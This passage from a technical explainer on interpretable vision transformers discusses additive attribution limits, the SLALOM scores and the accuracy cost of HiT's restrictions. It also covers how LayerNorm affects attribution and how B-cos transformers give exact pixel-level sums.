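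The proof uses sequences that repeat one word. Choose a word that has a nonzero score at some position *j*, where *j* is at least 2, and compare a sequence of *j* − 1 copies with a sequence of *j* copies. The transformer in the proof has no position embeddings, so all the copies have the same query, key and value. The softmax gives each of *k* copies a weight of 1/*k*, and their weighted average is

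$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,v=v,$$

whatever *k* is. The rest of the network receives this average and the embedding of the token from which it reads the class. Both are the same for the two sequences, so the outputs are equal. In the additive model the outputs differ by *w*<sub>j</sub>, which is not zero, and this contradiction completes the proof.

Adding heads or layers does not help. Each head computes an average with the same property. After the first layer, all the copies still have identical tokens, and these tokens are the same for both sequences, so the argument applies again to the next layer.

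Real language models do have position embeddings, which a network could in principle use to count the copies. Leemann and colleagues argue that the network would then have to undo the softmax for every possible sequence, and that the MLPs in models of realistic size are far too small for this. They don't prove this, so their case depends largely on experiments with unmodified models. They created texts from a vocabulary of ten words with known scores, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", and chose the labels so that the true log odds were the sum of the scores. They trained BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 on these texts and tested them on repetitions of "perfect". The true log odds grow by 1.5 with each repetition, but the transformers' outputs hardly changed, however many layers they had. Simple fully connected networks learned the additive pattern well.

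A four-layer BERT model, for example, gave an output of 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and −2.5 for "worst worst". Its output for "worst perfect" was 0.0, but an additive model fitted to the other four outputs gives a prediction that is off by about 2.6.

### SLALOM's two scores

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM). It gives every token a value *v* and an importance *s*, and computes

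$$F(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j\exp(s(t_j))}.$$

The value is the output that the token would produce alone. The importance determines how much the token counts when others are present. Adding the same number to every importance doesn't change the output, so SLALOM fixes the sum of the importances. In one movie review, the word "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so almost any other word could outweigh it.

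Running a model that behaves in this way on single words and pairs is enough to recover both scores. In the BERT example, the values of "perfect" and "worst" are the model's outputs for each word alone, 2.5 and −2.6. The output for the pair is 0.0, so the share of "perfect" must be (0.0 + 2.6)/(2.5 + 2.6), or about 0.51, which means the two words have almost the same importance. For a vocabulary of *n* words, this procedure needs 2*n* − 1 runs of the model. It is numerically unstable in practice, so the researchers instead fit the scores to the outputs for many shortened versions of a text.

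Two scores per token, as in SLALOM, predict the effect of removing tokens much better than one. Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten tokens from a text and compared the predicted change in output with the actual change. The most faithful version of SLALOM had a mean squared error up to 70% lower than the next-best method, which gives each token one score.

Multiplying a token's SLALOM value by the exponential of its importance combines the two scores into one. For a given text, this product is proportional to *av*, so it is the counterpart of a HiT contribution in a network with one layer and one head. The derivation starts from *a*(*v* − *y*), the rate at which the output changes if a token fades slightly from the input. Leemann and colleagues then drop *y* because it is the same for every token. But *y* is multiplied by *a*, which differs between tokens, so dropping it can change both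 the ranking and the sign. For the second patch in the first example, the rate is −0.125 but the simplified score is positive.

The simplified score nevertheless did well in a test that uses only how the tokens are ranked. On movie reviews, it matched SHAP, a widely used method that averages a token's effect over many combinations of other tokens. Products of weight and value can apparently rank tokens usefully even when they poorly predict the effect of removing one.

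### How far the proof reaches HiT

HiT resembles SLALOM more closely than BERT does. With one layer, one head and no pooling, a HiT logit is a SLALOM plus a constant. A patch's importance is its matching score, and its value is the dot product of its value vector with the class vector. These scores would not need to be fitted, because the network already computes them. A full HiT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so each patch has 144 pairs of scores, and from the second layer on the importances depend on the rest of the image. A separate map of the values would still show each patch's evidence for or against the class before the softmax weights it.

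The impossibility proof does not apply to HiT's normal use because it compares texts of different lengths, whereas HiT receives the same number of patches for every image of a given size. With a fixed number of patches, softmax attention can compute an additive function. For instance, if all queries were zero, each patch would have a weight of 1/784 in every image, and the logit would be an average of separate functions of the patches, much as in BagNet. The logit would still be additive with position embeddings, since they would only let each function depend on the patch's position. Attention is meant to give patches weights that depend on the image, and HiT stops being additive when training produces such weights.

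The argument becomes relevant once someone removes patches, because their number then varies. It applies more directly to HiT than to BERT. BERT's class token has its own key and value, so its share of the attention shrinks as more copies of a word appear, and the output can change with the number of copies. The proof leaves out this effect by treating the class token like any other token. HiT's class token has no key or value, so without position embeddings and pooling, an image made of identical patches would produce the same logit for any number of them.

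When an image's patches vary, no fixed score for a patch can predict the effect of every removal, as the first example shows. Adding the second patch lowers the output by 0.33 (from 2.0 to 1.67) when only the first patch is present, by 0.17 (from 1.67 to 1.5) when the first and third are present, and not at all when only the third is present.

### Dependence inside pooled blocks

In the late layers of the standard, pooled version of HiT, patches in the same block of 32 by 32 pixels also affect one another's values, so dividing the block's contribution equally among its 16 patches can understate how much a patch matters.

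Suppose a late MLP detects a heron's head only if the block contains both an eye and the base of the beak, which lie in different patches. The block's token contributes 1.6, so each of its 16 patches receives 0.1. If the attention weights stay about the same, replacing either the eye or the beak with water removes the whole 1.6. The two drops add up to 3.2, twice what the block contributes. They add up to more than the output because the MLP needs both features, whereas the drops in the first example added up to less because patches competed for attention.

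Pooling also makes it harder to remove a single patch. One can leave out a whole block, but after removing one patch of 8 by 8 pixels, one could either average the three remaining tokens or fill the gap with a blank token and average all four. The MLP may respond differently to each average.

### A LayerNorm before the classifier

Jeanneret and colleagues describe a LayerNorm before the classifier as part of the standard vision transformer but do not say whether HiT keeps it. If HiT does, the sum is exact only when the LayerNorm's scale is held fixed, as in the decomposition of CLIP. The LayerNorms applied to patch tokens do not cause this problem, because they normalize each token using only its own entries.

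Fixing the scale ignores each vector's effect on the scale. Suppose the class token is the sum of two perpendicular vectors whose entries average zero. The first has a standard deviation of 3 and a dot product of 15 with the class vector. The second has a standard deviation of 4 and a dot product of zero. Their sum has a standard deviation of 5, since 3² + 4² = 5², and the logit is 15/5 = 3. With the scale fixed at 5, the first vector contributes 3 and the second contributes zero. But without the second vector, the standard deviation would be 3 and the logit would be 15/3 = 5, so the second vector lowers the logit by 2 even though its calculated contribution is zero.

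Freezing the scale can also exaggerate a contribution. If two layers add the same vector to the class token, each appears to contribute half of the logit. Removing one layer's vector halves both the class token and its standard deviation, so the logit stays the same.

Research on language models gives an idea of how large these errors can be. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, reports removing every LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. The researchers replaced the standard deviations with constants, one group of LayerNorms at a time, while continuing to train the models. In the largest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the cross-entropy loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) rose by only about 0.03.

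They then compared two ways of measuring what an attention head adds directly to the output. Direct logit attribution keeps the LayerNorm's scale frozen and takes the dot product of the head's output with the vector for a word. One would calculate contributions the same way in a HiT with a final LayerNorm. The other method subtracts the head's output from the final sum and recomputes the LayerNorm. The two results differed by about 50% on average in the original GPT-2 Small, but they are identical in a model without LayerNorm.

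GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" that work mainly through the scale. They write vectors that hardly affect the ranking of words but change the length of the final sum, so the LayerNorm makes all the logits larger or smaller together. Frozen-scale attribution assigns these neurons almost no contribution. In the models without LayerNorm, they have practically no effect.

The 50% figure is for heads in a language model, and the error for patches in HiT could be larger or smaller. The small loss in GPT-2 suggests that a HiT with a constant in place of the final standard deviation might be almost as accurate, and its sum would be exact with nothing frozen. But the attention weights would still depend on the whole image. Removing LayerNorm was also only a partial solution in GPT-2, where it did not significantly improve attribution patching, a quick way to estimate how the output would change if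 one replaced an internal activation. That estimate depends on how the change passes through the later layers, where the softmax and the MLPs are still nonlinear.

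## How much accuracy do the restrictions cost?

On ImageNet, the Hindered Transformer (HiT) makes about one and a half times as many errors as an ordinary vision transformer of similar size. HiT-Base gives its highest score to the correct class for 75.0% of the validation images (its top-1 accuracy), while the best ViT-Base that Jeanneret and colleagues list reaches 83.6%.

### HiT beside ordinary vision transformers

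The ordinary models in the comparison, DeiT and its successor DeiT III, are plain vision transformers. Their names refer mainly to the recipes for training them on ImageNet without a larger dataset. Five smaller datasets test finer distinctions: 200 classes of birds (CUB), 120 of dogs, 196 of cars, 100 of aircraft and 37 of pets. For these, Jeanneret and colleagues trained HiT for another 300 epochs (passes through the training images). The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent.

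| | ImageNet | Birds | Dogs | Cars | Aircraft | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III, base | 83.6 | 84.9 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 95.0 |
| DeiT, base | 81.1 | 84.9 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 95.1 |
| HiT, base | 75.0 | 79.0 | 86.8 | 86.2 | 79.8 | 88.6 |
| DeiT III, small | 81.4 | 83.1 | 90.6 | 93.0 | 83.9 | 94.5 |
| DeiT, small | 79.8 | 83.0 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 83.4 | 94.3 |
| HiT, small | 71.4 | 76.1 | 80.3 | 85.2 | 77.4 | 88.5 |

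HiT-Base's accuracy is 5.5 to 8.6 percentage points lower than DeiT III's, and HiT-Small's is 6.0 to 10.3 points lower. The gap matters most where DeiT III makes few mistakes. HiT-Base makes more than twice as many mistakes as DeiT III on pets (error rates of 11.4% and 5.0%) and on dogs (13.2% and 6.0%).

In the caption of their accuracy table, Jeanneret and colleagues describe HiT's loss as clear, which fits the numbers better than their claim in the main text that HiT gains interpretability without a significant drop in performance. For comparison, *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (Yu, Si and colleagues, 2022) lists 75.5% accuracy for a ResNet-34 trained with a modern recipe. ResNet-34 is a fairly small convolutional network with 21.8 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HiT-Base.

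Some other transformers described as interpretable lose much less accuracy. A-ViT, which discards tokens as it goes, reaches 78.6% on ImageNet at the small size. ProtoPFormer, which compares tokens with learned prototypes, scores 84.9% on birds, above the small DeiT. But both let patch tokens attend to one another, so their predictions aren't sums over patches like HiT's. B-cos transformers also keep attention between patches but constrain the network differently. They are slightly less accurate than HiT, at 74.4% and 69.2% for the two sizes.

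### Differences in training

The models in the table differ in more than their connections. HiT starts with patches 8 pixels wide, while the ordinary models start with patches 16 pixels wide. The models also trained for different lengths of time, and DeiT III used a different loss.

HiT was trained on ImageNet for 600 epochs. The DeiT III paper reports 83.1% for a ViT-Base at 224 pixels after 400 epochs and 83.7% after 800. A 600-epoch run would presumably fall between these figures, which puts HiT-Base 8.1 to 8.7 points behind. The best ViT-Base in the DeiT III paper reaches 83.8%, slightly above the 83.6% in the HiT paper. The original DeiT also has a higher published figure, 81.8% instead of 81.1%, so the baselines in the table are, if anything, a little low.

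The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, penalises the model when the softmax over all classes gives the correct one a low probability. DeiT III uses binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With 300 epochs of training, switching to binary cross-entropy raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 80.9% to 82.2% and left ViT-Small's at 79.8%. A small HiT without pooling did worse with binary cross-entropy, reaching only 62.6% after 800 epochs, against 67.8% after 600 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore used ordinary cross-entropy for HiT, so HiT and DeiT III were each trained with the loss that suited them better.

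The small DeiT is a closer match. It was trained for 300 epochs with cross-entropy and the same label smoothing and optimiser as HiT, and reached 79.8%. HiT-Small reached 69.3% after 300 epochs, which is 10.5 points lower. The gap in the table is 8.4 points because HiT had twice as much training there. The recipes still differ in batch size, learning rate, image augmentation and regularisation.

Longer training helps HiT more than it helps an ordinary transformer. Doubling training from 300 to 600 epochs added 2.1 points for HiT-Small, while doubling it from 400 to 800 added 0.6 for ViT-Base. Jeanneret and colleagues believe that HiT had not converged, and they lacked the computing power to search training settings thoroughly. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from training that was too short or poorly tuned. But if another doubling added another 2.1 points, HiT-Small would reach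 73.5%, still 7.9 points below the small DeiT III.

The effect of patch size is harder to judge, because Jeanneret and colleagues report no HiT with 16-pixel patches.

### With and without pooling

Jeanneret and colleagues changed one part of HiT's design or training at a time, and these ablations give the best evidence of what causes the loss of accuracy. The ablation figures are all for ImageNet.

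| Model | Pooling | Loss | Epochs | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiT-Small | none | cross-entropy | 300 | 65.6 |
| HiT-Small | none | cross-entropy | 600 | 67.8 |
| HiT-Small | none | binary cross-entropy | 400 | 59.9 |
| HiT-Small | none | binary cross-entropy | 800 | 62.6 |
| HiT-Small | 2×2 average | cross-entropy | 300 | 69.3 |
| HiT-Small | 2×2 average | cross-entropy | 600 | 71.4 |
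| HiT-Base | none | cross-entropy | 600 | 71.5 |
| HiT-Base | 2×2 average | cross-entropy | 600 | 75.0 |
| HiT-s18 | 2×2 average | cross-entropy | 300 | 65.6 |
| HiT-s18 | 2×2 average | cross-entropy | 600 | 69.3 |
| HiT-s18 | 3×3 convolution | cross-entropy | 300 | 75.9 |

Average pooling raises accuracy by about 3.6 points at both model sizes. HiT-Small with pooling is as accurate as HiT-Base without it, so letting neighbouring patches combine raises accuracy about as much as quadrupling the number of parameters.

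Another table in the HiT paper gives 67.3% instead of 67.8% for what appears to be the same small model without pooling, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 0.5-point gap is larger than the standard deviation of about 0.1 points that Touvron and colleagues found between runs of their ViT-Base. With the lower figure, pooling would add 4.1 points to HiT-Small instead of 3.6, which doesn't change the argument.

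Pooling matters less on some of the smaller datasets. On cars, it raises HiT-Small from 83.9% to 85.2% and HiT-Base from 84.7% to 86.2%. Small details such as a badge or a headlight may be enough to identify many cars, but the experiments do not test this. On birds, HiT-Small scores 76.1% with or without pooling, while HiT-Base gains 2.7 points from it. On dogs, however, HiT-Base gains 6.6 points.

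The largest gain comes from replacing the average with a 3×3 convolution, which raises HiT-s18's accuracy by 10.3 points with the same 300 epochs of training. Both the layout of HiT-s18 and this convolution come from Yu and colleagues, who use the convolution to reduce the number of tokens. Jeanneret and colleagues left it out of their main model because its windows overlap.

Besides overlapping windows, the convolution has learned weights for each position in its window, so it can respond to a dark patch on the left of a bright one and ignore the reverse. Average pooling weights its four tokens equally, so any information about their arrangement must already be in the tokens, through the position embeddings. A 2×2 convolution with stride 2 would separate the two effects, because it has learned weights but no overlap. Each token would stay inside its own block, and the logit would still be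 an exact sum over blocks. Jeanneret and colleagues don't report testing this, so part of the 10.3 points might be available without leakage between blocks.

### How much can local windows do?

Networks that use only small squares of an image show how accurate a classifier can be without comparing distant parts. BagNet, the strictest example, scores each square separately. The released version with squares 33 pixels wide has a top-1 accuracy of about 67%, compared with 71.4% for HiT-Small, whose last tokens cover squares 32 pixels wide.

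This doesn't show that HiT's design is better, because Brendel and Bethge trained BagNet with the default settings of a standard PyTorch script that predates most of the improvements in HiT's recipe. BagNet is also slower than the ResNet-50 on which it is based, processing about 155 images per second against 570, because it shrinks its internal grid less.

Brendel and Bethge also measured how much ordinary convolutional networks depend on interactions between distant parts of an image. They divided each image into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together. Once the squares were more than about 30 pixels wide, the sum of the separate changes in the logit closely matched the joint change for VGG-16, an older network, as it must in BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions.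 This fits the idea that local evidence accounts for most of a classifier's accuracy and that the last few percentage points require relations across the image, although these networks also differ in other ways.

IdentityFormer is closer to HiT. It is a transformer in which the identity function replaces attention, so the MLPs process each token separately. The model then averages the tokens, normalises the result and applies a linear classifier. Yu and colleagues built a version with the same shape as the small DeiT and trained it for 300 epochs with mostly the same settings.

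| Small model, 300 epochs | How patches combine before the final average or class token | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IdentityFormer | not at all | 68.2 |
| IdentityFormer with a convolutional stem | overlapping windows at the input | 75.4 |
| DeiT | attention in every block | 79.8 |

Removing attention between patches lowers accuracy by 11.6 points here. The version with a convolutional stem recovers 7.2 of them. Its four small convolutions turn pixels into tokens that each cover a square about 35 pixels wide, overlapping its neighbours, instead of a separate square 16 pixels wide. Yu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to this wider view. But Touvron and colleagues raise the possibility in the DeiT III paper that convolutions at the input also make a transformer easier to train, so some of the gain may not come from the extra context.

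HiT's image-dependent attention weights bring no visible benefit in a comparison with the plain IdentityFormer, which simply averages its tokens. After the same 300 epochs, HiT-Small without pooling reached 65.6%, 2.6 points less than IdentityFormer. IdentityFormer's average gives each token the same fixed weight, so the model is region-faithful apart from the normalisation before the classifier. The comparison is rough because the models have different activation functions and training settings, and Jeanneret and colleagues do not state the patch size of HiT without pooling. If its patches were 8 pixels wide, each of its tokens would cover only a quarter of the area of an IdentityFormer token.

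Yu and colleagues' main IdentityFormers have four stages, with a convolution before each one to reduce the number of tokens. The first convolution has windows 7 pixels wide, placed 4 pixels apart. Each of the other three combines a token with its neighbours on both sides, which widens its view by twice the current spacing, and then doubles the spacing. The width of the square behind each token therefore grows as follows:

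$$7,\qquad 7+2\cdot 4=15,\qquad 15+2\cdot 8=31,\qquad 31+2\cdot 16=63.$$

A final token covers a square 63 pixels wide, about 8% of the area of a 224-pixel image. With these windows and no other mixing, accuracy rises from 74.6% with 11.9 million parameters to 80.4% with 73.3 million. The largest model is 5.4 points more accurate than HiT-Base, which has more parameters and trained for twice as many epochs. It is 1.4 points less accurate than the original DeiT-Base, which reaches 81.8%.

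Much of HiT's accuracy loss therefore seems to come from how little of the image each token covers and how crudely neighbouring tokens combine. However, widening the windows makes the explanation coarser. IdentityFormer's output still divides exactly among its 49 final tokens once the scale of the last normalisation is fixed, but each token's contribution belongs to a square 63 pixels wide that overlaps its neighbours, and the network provides no way to divide that contribution further.

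HiT-s18 with convolutional pooling reaches 75.9% accuracy, which falls between the IdentityFormers with 12 blocks (74.6%) and 24 blocks (78.2%). Here too, once neighbouring patches can combine, there is little sign that HiT's attention improves on a plain average.

### The class token's share of the loss

Jeanneret and colleagues don't report the accuracy of their intermediate block, which stops the patch tokens from attending but keeps the class token's MLP. Their experiments therefore can't show how much each of HiT's two main restrictions lowers accuracy.

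CaiT provides some indirect evidence, because it restricts the class token while the patches still attend to one another. In the CaiT paper, Touvron and colleagues compared several arrangements based on the small DeiT, which scored 79.9% in their tests.

| Arrangement | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Class token present in all 12 blocks | 79.9 |
| No class token, average of the patch tokens | 80.3 |
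| 10 blocks for the patches, then 2 for the class token | 80.3 |
| 11 blocks for the patches, then 1 for the class token | 80.6 |
| 12 blocks for the patches, then 2 for the class token | 80.8 |

Preventing the patches from reading the class token does not reduce accuracy in these tests. The last arrangement has 26 million parameters, compared with DeiT's 22 million, but the arrangements with 12 blocks in total are no larger than DeiT. In a bigger CaiT, the researchers also removed the class token from its own keys and values, as HiT does. Accuracy was 83.31% with the token removed and 83.44% with it included, a difference they consider probably insignificant.

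The row with no class token is the most direct evidence about the effect of the missing MLP. This model applies no MLP after averaging its patch tokens, yet it is slightly more accurate than the ordinary DeiT. So a vision transformer can do without nonlinear processing after the final summation if its patches have already exchanged information.

In an ordinary transformer, MLPs process mixtures of information from distant patches before the model averages its patch tokens, so they could detect, say, a beak in one place together with long legs in another. No MLP in HiT receives information from both places. The intermediate block would restore this ability, because its class token passes through an MLP after collecting values from the whole image. Removing that MLP could therefore reduce HiT's accuracy much more than the CaiT experiments suggest.

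Training the intermediate block with HiT's recipe would show which restriction causes most of the loss. If it scored close to HiT's 75.0% at the base size, most of the loss would come from the cut in attention between patches. If it scored close to an ordinary ViT-Base, the main cause would be the missing MLP, and designers could look for a less drastic way to keep the sum exact than removing the MLP.

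More recent work confirms that separating the class token from the patches lowers accuracy only slightly when attention remains. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, gave the two kinds of token separate weights but let them attend to one another as usual. In a large model of the DINOv2 family, a linear classifier on the features scored between 85.0% and 85.2% on ImageNet, depending on which blocks had separate weights, compared with 85.4% for the original. Separate weights in all blocks improved the patch features, raising the average score for labelling image regions from 64.5 to 65.9.

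### How much attention does classification need?

Yu and colleagues' other models suggest that simpler ways of exchanging information between patches provide most of the accuracy benefit of attention. Their PoolFormerV2 averages each token with its neighbours in every block. Their RandFormer mixes tokens across the whole image in the last two stages, using random weights that are never trained.

| Parameters (millions) | IdentityFormer (%) | RandFormer (%) | PoolFormerV2 (%) |
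|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| 21.3 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 80.7 |
| 30.8 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 |
| 56.1 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 82.2 |
| 73.3 | 80.4 | 81.4 | 82.6 |

The parameter counts exclude RandFormer's frozen random weights, which add fewer than a million. Averaging neighbours beats random mixing across the whole image at every size, which again suggests that local context matters.

The same researchers built ConvFormer, which mixes information between patches with learned convolutions, and CAFormer, which replaces those convolutions with ordinary attention in the last two stages. Attention raised accuracy from 83.0% to 83.6% in the smallest pair of models and from 84.5% to 85.2% in a pair with about 57 million parameters. Stacked convolutions also carry information between distant patches, so ConvFormer's predictions are no more divisible into patch contributions than an ordinary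 transformer's. These results show that classification doesn't require attention, but they leave open whether it requires interaction between patches.

*Patch Pruning Strategy Based on Robust Statistical Measures of Attention Weight Diversity* (2025) reports an accuracy loss of less than 3% after removing over 90% of the patches. This suggests that many patch tokens are redundant by the time the model discards them. But it provides little evidence about HiT, because the remaining tokens in the pruned model can attend to one another and may already hold information from the tokens that are later dropped.

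Ordinary transformers have meanwhile improved a little. With ImageNet training alone, the small ViT-5 of Wang and colleagues reaches 82.2%, 10.8 points above HiT-Small, and the base-sized version is 9.2 points above HiT-Base. The gap grows when ordinary transformers are trained on more data. With Touvron and colleagues' DeiT III recipe, ViT-Base reaches 85.7% after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a dataset about ten times as large, but Jeanneret and colleagues report no comparable run for HiT.

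Several of the changes in ViT-5 would be compatible with HiT's exact sum. Normalising the queries and keys, which made training more stable, affects only the attention weights. ViT-5 also removes the biases from its value vectors and from the normalisation layers before them. Doing the same in HiT would remove one of the arbitrary choices in dividing up the logit. Wang and colleagues found that dropping the biases from the queries, keys and values improved accuracy, so this change might not reduce HiT's accuracy.

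## Can a transformer keep full attention and still give an exact sum?

A vision transformer can let all its patches attend to one another and still give an exact sum if the sum is over the input pixels and each pixel's coefficient can depend on the whole image. B-cos transformers work this way. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of the linear layers in standard networks with a slightly different operation, the B-cos transformation. The whole network is then equivalent to multiplying the image by a single matrix that depends on the image.

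### The B-cos transformation

An ordinary unit in a neural network computes the dot product of its weights *w* and its input *x*, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The result can be large because the two vectors point the same way, or simply because the weights are long. The B-cos transformation fixes the length of the weights at one and makes the angle count for more:

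$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w^{T}x,\qquad \hat w=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

The designer chooses B before training and usually sets it to 2. At B = 1, the unit is an ordinary linear unit whose weight vector has length 1. At higher values, the cosine factor shrinks the output whenever the input and the weights point in different directions. The output never exceeds the length of *x* and reaches it only when the directions match.

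The cosine depends on *x*, so the transformation is not linear. For any particular input, though, the cosine is just a number, and one can multiply it into the weights:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=w(x)^{T}x,\qquad w(x)=|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w.$$

Böhle and colleagues call a function of this form dynamic linear, meaning a linear map whose weights depend on the input.

Suppose an image has two pixels and a unit has the weight vector (0.6, 0.8), whose length is one. The table gives the unit's output for three images whose pixel vectors have length 5.

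| Image | Cosine | Output, B = 1 | Output, B = 2 | Output, B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 4.80 | 4.61 | 4.42 |
| (5, 0) | 0.60 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.08 |

With B = 2, the weights for the image (4, 3) become 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.576, 0.768). Multiplying each weight by its pixel gives two contributions of 2.304 each, which sum to the output, 4.608.

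Raising B leaves the output for the matching image unchanged and lowers the outputs for other images. The network can then produce a high score only if the weights in every layer point in nearly the same direction as their inputs. Because training raises the score of the correct class, the weights come to resemble patterns typical of that class. Böhle and colleagues tested this with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. As B rose, the network's effective weights looked more like the horse or car in the picture, and accuracy fell slightly, from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5.

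The exact sum would be much less useful without this alignment. Networks built from linear layers and ReLUs (activation functions that replace negative values with zero) also compute a linear function of each image, apart from their biases, but maps of the contributions are usually too noisy to interpret. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the B-cos transformation to networks that process graphs, also notes that both kinds of network can be rewritten exactly as a linear function of each input, but the weights of a ReLU network do not generally align with the input.

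### From one unit to a whole transformer

Several linear maps in a row make a single linear map, so if every part of a network is dynamic linear, the network reduces to one matrix. In *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023) worked through the parts of a vision transformer one by one.

In tokenisation, a B-cos layer can take the place of the learned matrix. The researchers used several convolutional B-cos layers here. Attention already has the right form, because its output is a linear function of the tokens once the softmax has set the weights. The researchers still replaced the value and output matrices with B-cos layers to encourage alignment. (In the *B-cos Alignment* models, only the output matrix changes.)

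In the MLPs, B-cos layers replace the linear layers. These layers are already nonlinear, so the MLPs don't need a GELU. Some versions add MaxOut, which computes two B-cos outputs for each unit and keeps the larger, so for a given image it only selects one of two sets of weights. The classifier averages the patch tokens and applies a last B-cos layer, so these models have no class token, whose starting value would not come from any pixel. A residual connection adds the identity matrix to the matrix of the step it bypasses.

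Multiplying all these matrices gives

$$y=W^{\text{class}}\,W^{\text{MLP}}_{L}W^{\text{att}}_{L}\cdots W^{\text{MLP}}_{1}W^{\text{att}}_{1}\,W^{\text{tok}}\,x=W(x)\,x,\qquad y_k=\sum_i W_{ki}(x)\,x_i.$$

Every matrix depends on the image. The logit *y*<sub>k</sub> is a sum with one term for each input value, and the terms inside a patch add up to that patch's contribution.

B-cos models encode each pixel with six values: red, green, blue, and one minus each of these. With only the usual three, a black pixel would be all zeros and could not contribute to the sum. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the sum for each class has 301,056 terms. Because the direction of a six-value vector is enough to determine a colour, the rows of *W*(*x*) can be displayed as colour pictures, which often look like the object.

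Unlike a sum over the tokens of an ordinary transformer, the product of matrices attributes evidence to the patch it came from, even after attention has moved it into another patch's token. In the earlier example, attention moves half of patch A's six units of evidence into patch B's token. The product attributes these three units to the pixels they came from, so patch A gets credit for all six.

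### Removing the constants

B-cos networks have no learned biases, because with them the output would be *W*(*x*)*x* + *b*(*x*) and the pixels' contributions would no longer add up to the logit. In small residual networks that Böhle and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with biases, *b*(*x*) accounted for most of the difference between the two highest-scoring classes when the networks used certain common kinds of normalisation. B-cos networks do add one fixed constant, the same for every class, but only after the sum, when a sigmoid turns each logit into a probability.

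Normalisation layers need a similar change. In LayerNorm, subtracting the mean is already linear, and B-cos models treat the division by the standard deviation as one more factor that depends on the image, so only the learned shift has to be removed. BatchNorm, the usual choice in convolutional networks, subtracts averages recorded during training. These constants don't come from the input image, so the B-cos version removes this subtraction as well as the learned shift.

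The holistic design goes further and applies LayerNorm only where the model computes attention weights. Normalising the values too would erase the length of the incoming tokens, so a well-aligned layer could no longer raise the final score. This placement also improved accuracy. With LayerNorm in its usual place and a shallow tokeniser, the vectors on the residual path were about 100,000 times as long as those attention added to them, so attention had almost no effect.

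Position embeddings are constants too, and the *B-cos Alignment* transformers keep them, so their pixel contributions sum to the logit minus the embeddings' contribution. Crediting each embedding to the patch at its position would give an exact sum over patches, but part of each patch's contribution would then depend on its location rather than its content. The holistic design avoids this by putting position into the attention weights. Each head multiplies its usual softmax by a second softmax over learned scores for pairs of positions. Nothing is added to the tokens, so the sum over pixels is exact. These models were clearly more accurate than B-cos transformers with position embeddings.

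### What a pixel's contribution means

A pixel's contribution in a B-cos transformer is exact for one image, but it also depends on other pixels. The pixel's coefficient contains attention weights, cosines and standard deviations from every layer, and all of these can change when another part of the image changes.

In the earlier example, a unit detects a long beak and long legs, with an input of 1 or 0 for each. Its weights are both about 0.71, and B = 2. When both features are present, the input aligns exactly with the weights and the output is 1.41, of which each feature contributes 0.71. When only the beak is present, the cosine between input and weights is 0.71 and the output is 0.5. The beak's contribution therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.71 when legs appear elsewhere in the image. Removing the beak when both are present lowers the output by 0.91, more than the 0.71 it contributed. The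 unit responds partly to the combination of features. The sum has no separate term for the combination, so its effect is included in the two features' coefficients.

This isn't the only exact sum, either. For the image (4, 3) in the first example, the frozen weights gave two equal contributions of 2.30. Another way is to multiply each pixel by the true slope of the output, which also accounts for how the cosine changes with the pixel. The slopes are about 0.41 and 0.98, so the contributions become 1.66 and 2.95. These also add up to 4.61, because doubling the whole image doubles the output. The frozen weights show how the network calculated its output for this image, while the slopes show how that output would respond to a small change.

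As with HiT's patches, one can interpret a contribution as how much the logit would drop if an input became zero and all the coefficients stayed the same. Here, no real image can contain this zero input, even if the coefficients could stay the same, because red and one minus red can't both be zero.

B-cos transformers are therefore not region-faithful. Other patches can alter every step between a patch's pixels and the logit, whereas in HiT without pooling they can alter only the weight a patch receives, not its value vector.

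An exact sum can also be correct but unhelpful. Böhle and colleagues found that some convolutional B-cos networks took large positive contributions for every class from the edges of the image, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps were accurate, but they showed bright edges for every class. Subtracting the average over classes made the object visible again. Böhle and colleagues preferred to change the training targets so that the network no longer had to give wrong classes strongly negative logits, and the contributions then concentrated on the object.

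### Accuracy against matched transformers

Larger B-cos transformers lose little or no accuracy compared with ordinary ones trained the same way. Böhle and colleagues trained both kinds on ImageNet for 90 epochs. Half the models had a convolutional stem, meaning four small convolutional layers that process the pixels before the first transformer block.

| Model | Ordinary, top-1 (%) | B-cos, top-1 (%) | Difference |
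|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | −10.3 |
| Small | 74.4 | 69.2 | −5.2 |
| Base | 75.3 | 74.4 | −0.9 |
| Large | 75.8 | 75.1 | −0.7 |
| Tiny, convolutional stem | 72.6 | 67.3 | −5.3 |
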